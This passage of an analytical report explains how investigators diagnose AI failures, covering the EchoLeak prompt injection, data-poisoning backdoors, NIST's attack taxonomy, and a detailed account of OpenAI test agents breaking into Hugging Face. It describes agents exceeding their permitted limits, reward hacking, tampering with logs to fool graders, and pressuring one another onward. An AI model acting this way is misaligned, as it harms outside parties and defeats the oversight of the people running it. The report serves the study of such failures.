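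The absence of such signs proves much less. An attacker can word an instruction like ordinary business correspondence, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because anyone can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) is equivalent to building a classifier that withstands them, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Attackers usually have to refine their text, so their earlier attempts may be easier to spot than the attack that worked. A run of failed tool calls, for example, may be a sign of an attack in progress. Conventional security teams share lists of such traces, known as indicators of compromise, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems need indicators of their own.

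The most direct test is to rerun the conversation without the suspicious text. If the chatbot promises the refund in 60 runs out of 100 with the notice and in none without it, the notice caused the promise. Replacing the text with something harmless of the same kind is better than deleting it, because deletion can also remove information the model needed. For example, in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name "Michael". It never answered in German when the prompt contained a different name or no name. The prompts with other names showed that the model was responding to "Michael" in particular, and not just to the presence of a name.

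Removing a text shows what effect it had, but not why somebody wrote it. An honest customer's outdated notice could also produce 60 promises when present and zero when removed. The investigator still needs the evidence about where the text came from and how it was crafted before calling it an attack.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection works because of how language models process text. David C explains this by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. In both attacks, a system treats data as an instruction. But a database handles commands differently from data, so programmers can enforce the separation by using parameterised queries, which prevent the database from ever interpreting what a visitor types as a command.

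A language model has no such separation to enforce. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark some of the text as data, or train the model to prioritise certain instructions. Both make attacks harder, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", an old security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them.

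Vassilev and colleagues also trace the problem to the mixing of data and instructions, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C doesn't dispute the resemblance, but he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix.

Diagnosis is also harder because the model has no separate channel for commands, so the logs don't show when it began to treat an email as an order. Investigators have to infer this from its behaviour, usually by removing the email and running the model again.

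The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak a company's confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to use Copilot in a way that led it to read the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed its fix in May, and both disclosed the flaw on 11 June. It scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

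In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes a familiar pattern: a system is open to data theft whenever it combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out.

EchoLeak was easy to diagnose because the people who reported it had written the email themselves. A real victim would have had much less evidence. Reddy and Gujral describe an email that looked like normal business and a leak that the user could not see. Only a record of what Copilot had read and sent would have exposed it. Nobody is known to have been harmed, so EchoLeak counts as an incident only under definitions that include near misses.

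### How likely an attack is to begin with

Attacks succeed far more often than ordinary conversations go wrong, so it is tempting to assume that a failure was probably an attack. That ignores how rare attacks may be. Suppose that ordinary conversations with the refund chatbot fail once in 10,000, while crafted ones fail 60% of the time. In one month the chatbot has a million ordinary conversations and 50 crafted ones. The expected numbers of failures are

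ordinary: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

crafted: 50 × 0.6 = 30

Of the 130 failures, 30 come from attacks, so the chance that any given failure came from an attack is about 23%. Most failures come from ordinary conversations because these are 20,000 times as common as crafted ones, even though a crafted conversation is 6,000 times as likely to fail.

Further evidence can quickly change the estimated probability that an attack caused a failure. Suppose there are 30 failures caused by attacks and 100 ordinary ones. Text addressed to the model appears in 80% of the attack failures and 2% of the ordinary ones, perhaps because a customer pasted in something odd. Of the 26 failures with such text, 24 are attacks, or about 92%. Of the 104 without it, 6 are attacks, or about 6%. Checking for such text is therefore worthwhile, even though it misses a fifth of the attacks.

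The share of failures caused by attacks also depends on how reliable the chatbot is. If the shop improves it until ordinary conversations fail only once in 100,000, the ordinary failures fall to 10, and the same 30 attack failures make up 75% of the total. As models get better at their normal work, a remaining failure is more likely to have been caused by an attack, unless the same improvements also stop attackers.

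The number of crafted conversations is usually the hardest figure to obtain. With 5 instead of 50, the original 23% falls to about 3%, and with 500 it rises to 75%. Public records are a poor guide, since *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) found that most attacks in the AI Incident Database were experiments that harmed nobody. A shop would do better to check a random sample of its own conversations, including those that went well. With 50 attacks in a million, though, it would need a very large sample to find any. The calculation also treats failures as independent. If one customer made all 50 attempts, the investigator should look for clusters of similar messages instead of judging each failure separately.

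### Whether the weakness or the attacker is the cause

Accounts of EchoLeak differ on its cause. Microsoft's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, described a flaw that lets "an unauthorized attacker" disclose information. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* described design flaws typical of assistants that retrieve documents. There is a more general disagreement over whether an exploitable weakness is an existing capability failure that the attacker merely found, or whether the attacker is the cause because nothing would have gone wrong without them. Companies that want to deflect blame have a reason to prefer the second view.

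Research on image classifiers complicated the first view by showing that adversarial examples can exploit useful patterns a classifier has learned, even though people often can't see them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered pictures so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled those pictures as cats and trained a new classifier only on such examples. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, unaltered pictures. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with cats.

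The classifier's weakness looks more like the product of a misspecified objective than a lack of skill. Its training rewarded accuracy, so it learned every pattern that improved accuracy, and nobody had required it to rely on the patterns people use.

Later work narrowed the finding. In a reply the same year, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that carried no such useful patterns, so some of them are bugs after all. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the patterns helped little in models trained by other methods, which suggests that they are closer to shortcuts than to general facts about cats. Neither result shows that more skill would protect a model from attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be easier to attack, and that making them more robust can lower their accuracy.

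Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why they work, and the NIST catalogue still uses both. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a request that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand an input that its safety training never covered. Greater capability can make this second problem worse, because the model understands more kinds of input.

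Later theoretical work suggests the weakness is more general. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. David C describes another weakness, which comes from how models read text rather than from conflicting training aims.

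Even if every model has some exploitable weakness, that weakness counts as a capability failure only when the task requires the missing skill. An assistant that reads email from strangers has to cope with hostile email, so EchoLeak was partly a capability failure. An assistant that reads only documents its owner wrote doesn't need that skill, so if someone smuggled a hostile document into its files, the attack would explain more of the failure.

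Investigators can also measure how much the attacker contributed by checking how often innocent inputs cause the same error. If honest customers with outdated notices regularly get refunds too, the shop's chatbot has a general weakness that the attacker exploited. If the chatbot fails only on one text that somebody refined over hundreds of attempts, that person's effort explains most of the failure. In either case, a record of the failure should include both the weakness and the attack.

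### When the attack is in the training data

Attackers who contaminate training data (data poisoning) often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When the model causes harm, the trigger may be the only part of the input that the attacker chose, and it can be as ordinary as a first name.

The German-speaking model had a backdoor of this kind. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The team then trained a copy on the same lists plus 100,000 similar ones that the ordinary model had written for other users, and this copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time.

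Clarke and colleagues use a simple statistical model to suggest why innocent data strengthens the poison. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the examples don't show which of them goes with speaking German. Training tends to attach the trait to the task, which is more prominent, so the trait doesn't appear in normal conversation. The innocent lists show the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation.

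A second experiment came closer to producing a value failure. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of minor tasks, under a system prompt saying that passing the grading script was its only goal. After training only on these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were innocent. Under an ordinary system prompt the rate was 4.5%, so a routine safety test would have found almost nothing. The model was small and the reported rates were the worst from each run, so they can't be used to predict the rates in larger systems.

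If an attacker had supplied those examples, this would be both an adversarial failure and a value failure, as with the rigged customer ratings. Fixing the prompt or banning the attacker would not remove what the model had learned.

Poisoning also makes the removal test less reliable. In the German experiment, removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 innocent ones would have prevented the backdoor. Identifying which set was the attack requires knowing who supplied each one and why. An auditor who trained a model on the suspicious lists alone would have seen no German and might have cleared them.

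A backdoor can also arise without an attacker. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers train a model with a prompt that openly requests bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and behaves well otherwise. Developers sometimes do this deliberately, and the second experiment used a system prompt of this type. Clarke and colleagues warn that such prompts could themselves become triggers. A saboteur and a well-meaning developer could therefore leave a model with the same backdoor, and investigators couldn't tell from its answers which of them was responsible.

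### How NIST sorts attacks

The NIST catalogue (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the system. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. The attacker may aim to make a system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an "integrity violation"), or to extract private information. With generative systems, the attacker may also aim to get past restrictions on what the system will produce ("misuse enablement").

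The examples in this table are all generative systems, and their placement is an interpretation.

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pastes in a fake notice to get a refund | Deployment | Integrity violation | Their own messages to the model |
| A stranger's email makes Copilot leak files | Deployment | Privacy compromise | A document the model reads |
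| Customers agree to reward false promises with top ratings | Training | Integrity violation | Part of the training data |
| A user gets past a safeguard to obtain harmful help | Deployment | Misuse enablement | Their own messages to the model |

The scheme is good at separating attacks that call for different evidence. An investigator would check the chat log for the first row, the retrieved documents for the second and the training records for the third. But every category involves an attacker, so the scheme is useful only once somebody at least suspects that there was one. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and leave conventional break-ins to other catalogues. The scheme also leaves out misuse that doesn't involve getting past a restriction, such as when a customer asks for a fake receipt and gets one.

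The catalogue's vocabulary can also mislead. In most writing on AI safety, "misaligned outputs" would suggest a model with a wrong objective. The catalogue lists them under integrity violations and uses the term for outputs that an attacker has steered. False promises from a model that learned to please customers would not count, unless someone had tampered with the ratings it learned from.

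## Diagnosing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few AI failures have been documented in such detail. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

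The agents were taking an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public but normally has those safeguards on. The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

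### What happened

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note asking other agents to upload it. The note was on a shared internal service that agents used to install software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but others found the note and began using the service to leave messages of their own.

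| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices this and the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board. They advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the service down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations restart. Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new board |
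| 10 July | Agents begin trying to get into Hugging Face |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face the next day and discloses it the day after |

The agents got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face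 shut out the rest on 13 July.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to do much of the reading, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the inquiry's dates and could remove confidential details. The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

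### Why incompetence does not explain it

The agents were good at what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that the agents had a cheat for all of ExploitGym within four hours. The cheat let them work out the "flag", the data that a model submits as proof that it has broken into its target.

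They then spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, the agents had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. (A "belief" or "motive" of an agent here means what it wrote in its reasoning and then acted on.)

The agents didn't know how they were graded, but this ignorance doesn't make the break-in a capability failure, because the task didn't call for that knowledge. Ignorance caused the break-in only in a loose sense. Agents that knew the grading would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated instead of attempting the task honestly, and would have succeeded sooner, within hours.

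The agents also understood their instructions. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another. The Institute for Security and Technology had asked to see the prompts in its commentary *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), to distinguish the models' behaviour from the effects of badly specified limits. In the transcripts that METR checked on this point, agents often noted that the attack was out of bounds, and none concluded that it was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Clearer wording had removed most of the resistance in the shutdown experiments, but the instructions in this case were already clear.

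More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined it, and a few refused. The agents were reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, and the high rate is weaker evidence of a shared cause than it would otherwise be. The agents were competent, recognised a limit and mostly went past it, which fits the definition of a value failure whatever their exact goal was.

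### Why no outside attacker is needed

The models attacked Hugging Face, but this would be an adversarial failure of the models only if somebody had manipulated them. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its records produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. Nearly all of those agents had started from ordinary ExploitGym tasks. Tracing the input, as one would trace a fake refund notice to a customer, leads back to OpenAI's own agents.

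As in this case, agents usually cause harm without an attacker's involvement. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 incidents in which agents had done real-world harm and found no attacker behind 62 of them.

The agents manipulated one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. The first agent resembles the victim of a prompt injection when considered alone, but the message came from another of OpenAI's agents, so the "attacker" was part of the system that failed.

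### Reward hacking learned in training

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had written during training. One agent had been asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to do this. It took control of the machine and changed the time there, and training rewarded that too. Probing of this kind and serious cases of agents sharing data through unauthorized channels both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

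IST classed the break-in as goal misgeneralisation three weeks before OpenAI published this evidence. A misspecified objective now looks like a better diagnosis for the cheating, because training rewarded the result however the agent got it. Misgeneralisation is the better diagnosis for the message board, because OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool and believes they carried the habit of working together over to settings where that tool was switched off.

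An outside reconstruction supports the second point. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026) built simplified copies of four stages of the incident and ran publicly available models on each stage 64 times. The models rarely asked other agents for help, but they did so much more often when the researchers added a line telling the model that it had been trained to collaborate.

The reconstruction also suggests that OpenAI's research model is not the only one that tends to cheat. One task was to fill in missing blood test results from files that were online, but the model had no internet access. GLM 5.2 tried to get online through the package service in all 64 runs. It expressed concern in 47 runs that making up the data would be deceptive, but it expressed doubts about the hacking in only 2, so whatever its training had taught it about dishonesty didn't extend to break-ins.

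The break-in probably wouldn't have happened if training hadn't rewarded cheating, but nobody has tested this directly. METR says it would help to remove parts of the training data and see whether the model's behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and METR could not run it even during the inquiry. The model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but that figure can't replace such a test because it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

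### Hard tasks with no acceptable way to stop

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. For a single task, the relative chance of coming up there was

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the more reasoning agents were allowed, the more often they used the board. The two effects are hard to separate, since an agent that is stuck will tend to use more of its allowance.

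ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken through the specified weakness. Only 22% had never been solved, perhaps because models sometimes reached the right flag by another route. The agent that started the main board had worked out that its own task was impossible, and its first message asked for ideas.

Failing an impossible task isn't a capability failure, because more skill wouldn't help. The diagnosis depends on what the model does next. If a failed cheat is penalised no more than giving up, the model has the same incentive to cheat as it has to guess a birthday it doesn't know. OpenAI's account describes the impossible tasks in this case as "without a safe exit". The fault was therefore partly a misspecified objective, since the agents had learned from rewards that favoured finishing over stopping. It was also partly an operator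 failure, because OpenAI gave persistent agents unsolvable problems and very large budgets.

This break-in would probably not have happened if the tasks had been solvable. The agents couldn't get the flag honestly, so they searched for clues about the scorer, and that search led to the attack. Slocum and colleagues can't measure the effect of solvability because all four of their tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks also may not stay rare. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training problem is solvable as intended, and customers will ask for impossible things too.

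### Gaps in isolation and monitoring

OpenAI unintentionally tested the effect of closing one of these gaps. On 5 and 6 July it closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator access to the shared service, withdrew their credentials and erased the board. Evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built another board. No single gap was necessary, because the agents could find a replacement. An investigator who tested the gaps one at a time might therefore have ruled out each one as a cause.

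The agents could not have broken into Hugging Face if their isolation as a whole had held, because they could not have reached the internet. This is the most certain of the four counterfactuals, but it reveals the least about the models, since better isolation would have stopped the agents without changing what they were trying to do.

It is less certain that monitoring would have prevented the breach. OpenAI had automated monitors reading the reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But that system came after the incident, when OpenAI had already studied what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if someone acted on it. After an alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, they let the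 evaluation continue.

This was an operator failure even by Großmann's standard of what people could have known at the time. Some OpenAI staff knew about the board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. OpenAI wrote in its shorter account that the early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it wrote that they "could have".

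### The purpose of the evaluation

ExploitGym asks models to hack, but that assignment does not explain the agents' conduct, because the same conduct appeared in ordinary work. The agents that started probing the shared service in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file. One of them used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for that file two months before the break-in. GLM 5.2 behaved similarly when it was asked for blood test results.

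The evaluation's purpose probably determined the break-in's scale and target. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some run for days and turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. METR thinks those filters would have stopped many of the actions. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material there about tests like theirs. A smaller test, or one with the filters on, might have produced cheating without a break-in.

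The operator switched off the filters deliberately and for a sound reason, since a test of maximum ability doesn't work if the model refuses to try. The operator failure was running that test behind barriers that similar agents had got through weeks before.

### A coincidence or a pattern

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for regarding the problem as "mostly prosaic", a set of ordinary faults with ordinary fixes. Mowshowitz argues that the causes produced one another rather than coinciding by chance.

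How often to expect a repeat depends on whether the three conditions are independent. Suppose each affects one agent in 100. If they are independent, all three coincide in one agent in a million, and a test with 20,000 agents will most likely include no such agent. But if an impossible task leads to extreme persistence half the time, and persistence leads to a message board half the time, all three coincide in one agent in 400, or about 50 agents in the same test.

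The evidence supports Mowshowitz on this point. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so that condition was not accidental. The boards also kept reappearing. After the rebuild, agents set up two within about five hours, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI researchers told METR that models had been improvising such boards since at least May. But the outcome, a large break-in at another company, remains rare.

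OpenAI and METR also describe the agents' aims differently. OpenAI's technical report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers, which is also how Hugging Face read it, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the peak and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and that the scorer was the main motive for about 60. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to METR's view and calls the whole effort a "failed metagame", an attempt to outwit a check that didn't exist.

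Besides stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating, the agents tampered with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. METR found small, successful tests of such tampering in about 7% of transcripts. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or runs. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to deceive automated graders and only rarely people.

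METR also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, like the agent in the sphere experiment that kept following another bot while it lost points. This complicates the view in *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which called the event a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Many of the agents that took this risk thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have had little to lose. Helping other agents may have been a second goal, or just something to do once success at their own tasks was out of reach.

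The sharpest disagreement is over what counts as repairing the model. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt, and it describes such measures as reducing misalignment. Mowshowitz worries that this mistakes suppressing the behavior for fixing its underlying cause. The shutdown experiments left the same doubt. Because customers use the model with the production instructions, the result is reassuring about the product, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would do in settings those instructions don't cover.

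Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, takes nearly the opposite view to Mowshowitz and calls the event a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Either effective isolation or agents that stayed within their instructions would have prevented the break-in, so the counterfactual test doesn't rank one above the other. The two fixes differ in what else they would have prevented. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems. Keeping agents off the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not by itself have stopped them from attacking OpenAI.

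## How courses, textbooks and school guidance divide AI risks

Most people learn how AI goes wrong from a course, a textbook or an official summary, which usually sorts the risks into three or four categories. When they encounter a new failure, they will probably try to fit it into one of those categories. If a category covers two different causes, people have less reason to ask which one caused the failure.

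### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to just one of them would have prevented the harm. Dragan, who co-wrote the plan, had already used much the same four categories in a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*.

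DeepMind chose these categories to group dangers that call for similar defences. The category depends largely on who has bad intent, which is the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment and nobody in a mistake.

"Knowingly" is the hardest word in the scheme to interpret. In the everyday sense, a refund chatbot that learned to please customers doesn't know that it is doing harm. DeepMind uses the word much more broadly, to cover any intrinsic reason for the harm, meaning one that lies in the model or its training. Its plan describes a trading system that is rewarded for profit and penalised for insider trading only when caught. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, and DeepMind would still call it misaligned.

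In another DeepMind example, closer to the chatbot, a model commented on an argument after the user had said whether they liked it, and its verdict matched the user's opinion 80% of the time. This may be because human raters rewarded agreement during training. By the same reasoning, the chatbot trained on satisfaction ratings is misaligned even if it has come to treat generous refunds as what the shop wants, a case that Christiano's definition left open.

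The broad definition makes plain errors hard to classify, though. The chatbot that had no information about the shop's policy made a mistake, because the missing fact lay outside the model. But its habit of filling such gaps with what most shops do is part of the model. DeepMind's intrinsic reasons include flawed beliefs as well as flawed goals, so a strict reader could call the habit misalignment. DeepMind's own example of a mistake has the same problem, since it involves an AI system that took a sarcastic suggestion seriously and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Poor recognition of sarcasm is a property of the model, and a tester could find it without knowing anything about the user.

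Attacks can fall under either misuse or mistakes. The customer who pasted in a fake notice from head office was a user deliberately causing harm, so this is misuse. If a stranger had hidden the notice on a product page, the user would be innocent, and DeepMind's definition of misuse mentions only the user. The closest area would then be mistakes, because the chatbot wouldn't have known it was causing harm, but the case may not fit any area.

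The company's public announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses simpler definitions. It replaces "mistakes" with "accidents" and defines misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. In its example, someone asks an AI to book cinema tickets, and the AI hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people have already taken. This definition of misalignment is close to a value failure and narrower than the plan's, which includes biased loan decisions.

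The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment and leaves out mistakes. DeepMind argues that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely and should work about as well for AI. This focus is reasonable for a plan about catastrophes, but it makes the plan a poor introduction to mistakes.

### A quiz that asks for the cause

The announcement also points readers to *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* (Vika and Shah, 2025), released seven weeks before the plan. The course outline doesn't use the four areas, and the 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises are mostly about where misaligned goals come from and what to do about them.

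In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna ask learners to classify AI failures using two questions. This exercise comes closer to teaching diagnosis than anything else in these materials.

| Kind of failure | Was the training data incorrect? | Does the model act competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralisation | No | No |

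Specification gaming occurs when a model exploits a misspecified objective. Capability misgeneralisation is a capability failure in unfamiliar conditions. Conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the study in which an agent ran past a coin, illustrated such a failure by changing the contrast of the agent's visual input.

Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, but the workbook names only three. It omits a model with incorrect training data that also fails to pursue any goal competently. A shop could produce such a model by training its chatbot on garbled refund records.

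Learners then classify four cases. In one, an agent playing the video game Qbert lures an enemy off a cliff to earn an extra life, and repeats this forever instead of finishing the level. In another, an agent has to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depends on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flips the red block over instead. Both look like specification gaming, because the agents earned their rewards without doing what the designers wanted.

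The other two cases are harder. In one, InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives a user detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether training rewarded replies like this one (specification gaming) or merely failed to rule them out (goal misgeneralisation). The user's intent also matters, but the quiz has no option for misuse. In the last case, GPT-3 fails to repeat an adversarially generated piece of text. The quiz has no option for an attack either, so learners will probably choose capability misgeneralisation.

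The quiz in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* offers "it depends" as an answer for cases with too little information. This is its most useful feature, because it teaches that the same output can have different causes. But the course allots only three minutes to the exercise, and the workbook has no answer key.

### Headings written for catastrophes

*Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), uses four headings: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Malicious use includes bioterrorism and AI built to persuade people. The race is between companies and between armed forces. Organisational risks are the ways the institutions that build and run AI make catastrophic accidents more likely. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control.

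The section on rogue AIs begins with proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Satisfaction ratings are such a stand-in, so the chatbot that learned from them belongs in this section, with systems that seek power and deceive people. The closest category for a plain error is organisational risks, which includes other accidents. This groups capability failures with operator failures and directs attention to the people who run the model. However, a later chapter of the book separates some of these causes into sections on robustness and alignment.

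Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* mainly for policymakers, but its categories are likely to reach teachers because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society, such as lost jobs). Malfunctions include both "reliability challenges" and "loss of control", so a plain error and a wrong objective share a main heading. The subheadings only partly separate them. The chatbot that learned to please would count as a reliability problem, because its promises are unreliable and its owners can still switch it off, even though the cause is a wrong objective.

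Stamos's Stanford lecture slides, *AI Safety Part I*, separate errors from wrong objectives. They list four kinds of AI safety problem: alignment, accidents, misuse and societal problems. The example of an accident is a self-driving Waymo car hitting a pedestrian, and the example of an alignment problem is an AGI pursuing misaligned goals. Another slide describes the alignment community as working on existential risks with a timeline of 4–25 years. Wrong objectives were already involved in GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 and the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in, but a student could conclude from these slides that such objectives are a problem for the future.

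### A course arranged by outcome

BlueDot Impact, a London-based nonprofit, runs free online courses and has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022. It recommends starting with a 25-hour course open to people of any background. The current outline of its *AGI Strategy* lists three "pathways to harm": loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. An earlier edition offered a choice of four: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure.

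Most of these headings name an outcome, and one outcome can have several causes. Critical infrastructure could collapse because a model misread a sensor, because an attacker misled the model, or because the model had learned to cut costs regardless of the consequences. The current edition also has a lesson on responding to the Hugging Face incident, but it is in the first unit, on the race to AGI, rather than the unit on pathways to harm.

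BlueDot Impact teaches causes more directly in its technical course. The *Unit 1* reading list includes an introduction to specification gaming and an article on reward hacking by recent models. But the course requires a basic understanding of how language models are trained. A policy official who takes only the introductory course may never see these readings.
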